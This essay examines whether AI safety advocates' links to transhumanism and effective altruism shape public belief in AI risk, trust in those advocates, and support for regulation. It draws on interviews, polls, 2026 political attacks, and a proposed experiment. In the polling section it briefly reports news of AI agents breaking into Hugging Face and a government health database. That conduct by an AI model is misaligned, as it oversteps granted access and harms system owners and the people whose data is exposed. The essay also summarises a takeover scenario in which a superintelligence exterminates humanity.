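AI safety advocates, who argue publicly for research, rules or delay to reduce AI risk, have worried about their reputation since at least 2010. A link with transhumanism could affect belief in the risk, trust in the people who warn of it, and support for policy, and each of these can change without the others. Suppose a voter hears that superintelligence could kill everyone, then learns that the man who said so has paid to have his head frozen after death and hopes to live for thousands of years. She might decide that the danger is less likely than she thought. She might stop trusting him but still believe the warning, because she has heard it from other people too. Or she might find him sincere and still not want a treaty that people like him helped to write. There is much more evidence about belief in the risk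 than about trust or policy support.

### Horgan and Pinker

The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv in 2008. In his introduction to a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admitted that the first "didn't go well" because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had by then been publicly alarmed about AI for about four years. But the mistake was easy to make, because Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute ran that year's Singularity Summit in San Jose, where Horgan, as the token sceptic, debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of enthusiasts.

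In the later interview, Horgan asked how the two men's visions differed, and Yudkowsky gave eleven points. One was that AI is a software problem, so nobody can predict its arrival from the speed of computer chips. Another was that merging people with machines probably won't produce the first superhuman minds. He pointed out that cars had existed for a century before anyone could start to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and that such a horse would still lose a race to a car. He also thought it was false to tell people they were on "a default trajectory to great and wonderful times". When Horgan asked whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky said he didn't want to be a cyborg.

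Horgan, who had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, asked Yudkowsky why that view was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He added that a person has to look inside the closet to find out whether there are goblins in it, however foolish the people who believe in them seem.

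Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, wrote that he used to find the cult funny but that it now scared him because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. Some of the world's richest men, including Altman, Musk and Thiel, had taken up a version of the Singularity and were close to a president who had slashed AI regulation. Horgan thought effective altruism gave such people "intellectual cover". His essay doesn't mention that anyone from the same circles wants to stop these men, although Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book demanding it the month before. He had corrected his mistake about one man but still wrote as if everyone in the movement were confident.

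Horgan distrusts the whole movement and doubts its forecasts, but he also thinks AI makes a world war more likely, and he counts the cuts to regulation among his reasons for fear. He could therefore support many of the rules that safety advocates want without changing his opinion of the advocates.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has criticized the forecasts themselves. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a superintelligence covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public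 debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth.

Pinker's first heading is "Really? Really?", and the passage does sound far-fetched, but disbelief in a detailed story is weak evidence against the general claim. Yudkowsky had told Horgan that every added detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story easier to believe. The chance that AI will kill everyone in exactly this way could be one in ten thousand while the chance that it will do so in some way is one in five. Pinker also tells his readers that 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 can't be the scenario's date for the end of humanity.

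In his subtitle, he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Someone who accepts that distinction can reject Alexander's odds and still want companies to make AI safer.

### Changing the words

In August 2010 a LessWrong member who posted as multifoliaterose argued in "Existential Risk and Public Relations" that people who first hear an idea from someone they find ridiculous become less willing to consider it when anybody else brings it up. If that is right, Yudkowsky's grander claims about his own work could have made a catastrophe more likely. Wood later gave a similar account of how enthusiasts put critics off, but neither writer measured the effect.

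The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in early 2013. It had a business reason to change its name, because it had just sold its Singularity Summit to Singularity University and people could easily have confused the two organisations. It may also have found the word "Singularity" embarrassing.

Yudkowsky wrote on his website that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when he founded the Institute, and that it had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He told readers to "forget the word" and consider what happens when technology produces minds smarter than people. He told Horgan that "Singularity" had become a "suitcase word", packed with incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it.

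In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a wider retreat from the movement's language by some people who shared Kurzweil's expectations but found his view of history mystical. Fisher and Severini doubt that these people also gave up the movement's assumptions, and they use Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as their example. That may be a fair criticism of Bostrom, but Yudkowsky's new words were more accurate. He meant Good's intelligence explosion, and a listener who heard "Singularity" was likely to think of Kurzweil, as Horgan did.

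Wood (2022), in *The Singularity Principles*, complained that people snigger and roll their eyes when the Singularity comes up. When he announced a political project called RAFT 2035 a few years earlier, he explained that he had moved "transhumanist" into the background because the word "tends to provoke many hostile reactions". He also played down "technoprogressive". He soon returned to the first term, subtitling his 2021 book *The Case for Active Transhumanism*. Neither Wood nor the Institute seems to have checked whether the new words persuaded anyone.

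Another of the movement's words, "superintelligence", has meanwhile become official. *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended Trump's change of terminology to the department's emails, speeches, websites and job titles. Few people can now think that using the word marks someone as an Extropian. But the cable applies it to AI that already exists, so some listeners may hear a warning against building superintelligence as a complaint about the software they use at work.

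### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In mid-September 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Most reports attributed the post to the department as a whole, but Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, credited a screenshot to @DoWCTO, an account named for the department's chief technology officer.

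Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the post followed calls from several leading figures in AI to slow development. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump said, "The robots will not be taking over", and called the whole thing a hoax.

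Trump denied the risk, while Michael and Sacks attacked the people who warn of it. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) interpreted the attacks on the movement as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

None of the remarks in these reports mentions transhumanism, and effective altruism was probably a more convenient target. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men and 75% were white, which makes the movement easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. Its best-known supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, is in prison for fraud. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Peter Singer (2026), the philosopher whose essay on a drowning child helped inspire the movement, says a memo circulating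 in the White House accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families". Attacking transhumanism would also have meant attacking some of the administration's friends, since Horgan's list of men attracted to the Singularity includes Thiel and Andreessen.

The accusation of influence is partly true. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that many of Anthropic's early staff and backers had ties to the movement. Neither Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

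Attacks on effective altruism come from the left too. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the *New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. On the right, Atwell (2026) was still attacking the movement in December, in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*. A safety advocate with these connections may therefore look like a servant of billionaires to one reader and a threat to American business to another.

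### Allies who dislike transhumanism

Part of the populist right wants strict limits on AI because it is hostile to transhumanism. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* has a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who published a book in 2023 about what he considers transhumanism's war against humanity. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley told a conservative conference that Americanism and the transhumanist revolution could not coexist. Later that month he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing. A year later, the Department of War's account used the word "Americanism" to attack the movement most closely associated with that sort of caution.

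In October 2025 Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, despite the institute's ties to the transhumanists he opposes. Signing didn't require him to trust them, since the statement leaves open what should happen if the ban is lifted. He can support it because he sees the AI companies as the transhumanists. Learning more about transhumanism might increase support for a ban among people who share his view, even if it lowered their trust in some of the ban's other supporters.

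The alliance could break down over human enhancement. Yudkowsky hopes people will one day become much smarter and live much longer, which Bannon would presumably see as another form of what he is fighting now. They can ignore this disagreement while both are trying to stop the AI companies, but their opponents have every reason to bring it up. Nolan and Forlini report a related fear, that the attacks on effective altruism could destroy the common ground the parties were quietly finding on AI rules.

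### What the public has heard of

Most Americans can't have held these connections against safety advocates in early 2025, because hardly any had heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with links to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April of that year. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1–2% showed any real knowledge of it. Fewer people claimed to have heard of longtermism than of the made-up term, and about as many recognised Nick Bostrom as recognised a fake name.

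Polls without such checks can be badly wrong. From 1,000 interviews, YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. In response, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports a survey of 6,130 people in which 19% claimed to have heard of it but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks.

These figures limit how much the association can have affected national opinion. Suppose 2% of adults knew about the movement, and this made them 20 percentage points less likely to believe in AI risk. The national figure would fall by 0.4 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The effect could still be serious among journalists, officials and donors, who are more likely to have heard of these groups and have more influence over policy. Awareness of transhumanism may also differ from awareness of effective altruism.

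Among people in the survey who knew about effective altruism, between 65% and 70% viewed it favourably and 20% to 28% unfavourably. People who had heard of FTX, Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange, gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. The scandal may have hurt the movement's reputation by association, but people who follow financial news could also be harder to impress for other reasons. Respondents were rating the movement, and the two groups may have held similar views of its warnings about AI.

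Rethink Priorities then gave people who hadn't heard of effective altruism a short description of it, which listed AI among its concerns. About 57% responded favourably and 7% unfavourably. Democrats liked the description more than Republicans did, by 67% to 50%, so a partisan gap existed before the administration's campaign.

All of this predates September 2026. When officials denounce an obscure movement, they also publicize it, and Nolan and Forlini asked whether the campaign would give effective altruism its biggest platform yet. Far more than 2% of people may now know about it.

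### Polls on the risk

Americans worry about AI regardless of what they have heard about the people who warn of it. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier the figures were 50% and 10%, so the change could be due to chance. In October, an AP-NORC poll also found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

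People can want AI to slow down without fearing extinction, for example because they expect it to cut jobs, as seven in ten respondents did in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans did say that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. "Moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so this result can't be compared with Alexander's odds. But it does show that the idea that AI could destroy humanity has spread far beyond the tiny share of the public who could explain effective altruism in early 2025.

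There is less evidence about policy. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside its statement. In the poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The Institute was campaigning for that position, and people who agree with it in a poll may not accept the consequences of a real ban.

Nolan and Forlini observe that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. This doesn't show that the campaign backfired, because other events could explain the growth. In the same weeks, Altman and Amodei warned about the dangers of AI, and the news covered break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and at an Australian government health database. These events could have increased worry even if the campaign held it back a little.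 Belief in the risk could also have risen while trust in effective altruists fell.

If the attacks worked, they should have worked best on Republicans. In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a small gap for American politics. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides another baseline, reporting answers by party from about 1,300 adults surveyed in February and March and a similar number in June and July. Repeating the questions now would show whether Republicans have become less worried, although it couldn't prove why.

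The effect may be weak. Two in three Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (International Business Times, *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI*, 2026), and people who distrust him on the subject may discount what he says about those who disagree with him.

### Experiments with the message

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments in 2025 with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described the harm it already does to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then measured how worried people were about different dangers. Because of the random assignment, the experiments can separate causes that a poll can't.

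In an experiment, headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as biased software. Participants were much more concerned about present harms throughout. The experiment tested a common complaint about AI safety advocates, that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it does not show what happens in institutions. Regulators have limited staff and foundations have limited budgets, so putting resources into one problem may leave less for another, even if everyone involved worries about both.

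*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats the complaint as a philosophical argument. Critics blame talk of existential risk for several things, including more hype and investment in AI. The paper considers whether each has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from current harms. For example, investment grew while more people were talking about extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both.

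Hoes and Gilardi's results show that a warning can change what people believe about AI. Their experiments varied the message but not its source, so they can't show whether people would have resisted the same warning from a transhumanist.

### When the companies give the warning

The leaders of AI companies now give much the same warning as the people whose ideas they once drew on. Altman and Amodei did so in September 2026, and Singer adds that some designers of these systems say AI may eventually wipe out humanity. People who doubt Yudkowsky because of his past can therefore hear about the danger from others.

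Some evidence suggests that this link matters to politicians. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. According to Fisher and Severini, less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that the world must take the warnings seriously. Extropians had been arguing about the same danger since 1996, but no Secretary-General had cited them. However, Guterres had also had six months to see what ChatGPT could do, which may have persuaded him more than the signatures did.

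Company leaders face a different suspicion, that they talk about AI's power and dangers for commercial gain. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treat talk of AGI as a science-fiction dream or "a marketing ploy". Transhumanists may be partly to blame for the first reaction, but hardly for the second. Andreessen has accused some people who warn about AI of being "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out their competitors. A commenter on Singer's essay complained that the effective altruists running tech companies alternate between talk of utopia, warnings and self-flagellation.

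If a campaign replaces its transhumanists with executives, people may therefore see it as greedy instead of strange. They may even still see it as strange. When the executives called for slower development, the administration blamed effective altruism.

### An experiment with the speaker

No published experiment seems to have varied a speaker's transhumanist ties while keeping the warning the same. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly divide participants into five groups, four of which would read an identical short warning about superintelligence:

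- The first group reads no warning, which gives a baseline.
- The second reads it from "a computer scientist", with no other details.
- The third learns that the computer scientist is a transhumanist who has signed up for cryonics.
- The fourth learns that the computer scientist is an executive at a leading AI company.
- The fifth learns that the computer scientist spends his holidays looking for Bigfoot.

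The Bigfoot hunter is included as a comparison, since transhumanism might reduce trust only because it seems odd. If he and the transhumanist lost the same amount of trust, transhumanism itself would probably not be the cause.

Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and say whether they support a law requiring safety tests and whether they support a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The researchers should wait until after these questions to ask those who had read the warning how far they trusted its author, because asking earlier could prompt them to doubt the warning before they answer.

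The groups would have to be large. Suppose half of those who read the plain version support the treaty, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people,

or nearly 8,000 in all. A two-point drop would take about 9,800 people in each group. If a study with a few hundred participants found no effect, it would therefore be very weak evidence that the association is harmless.

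A second version could recruit legislators' staff and journalists, who are more likely to have heard of these movements. There are too few of them to form such large groups, so this version could detect only big effects. Researchers could also describe the speaker as an effective altruist, to test the connection that politicians actually use.

It isn't obvious which way the results would go. People usually give more weight to testimony that goes against the speaker's own interest, such as a brewer's warning about alcohol. A transhumanist who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age has a strong reason to want it soon. If he asks governments to stop it anyway, a listener who understands what he would be giving up might trust him more than someone who never had that hope.
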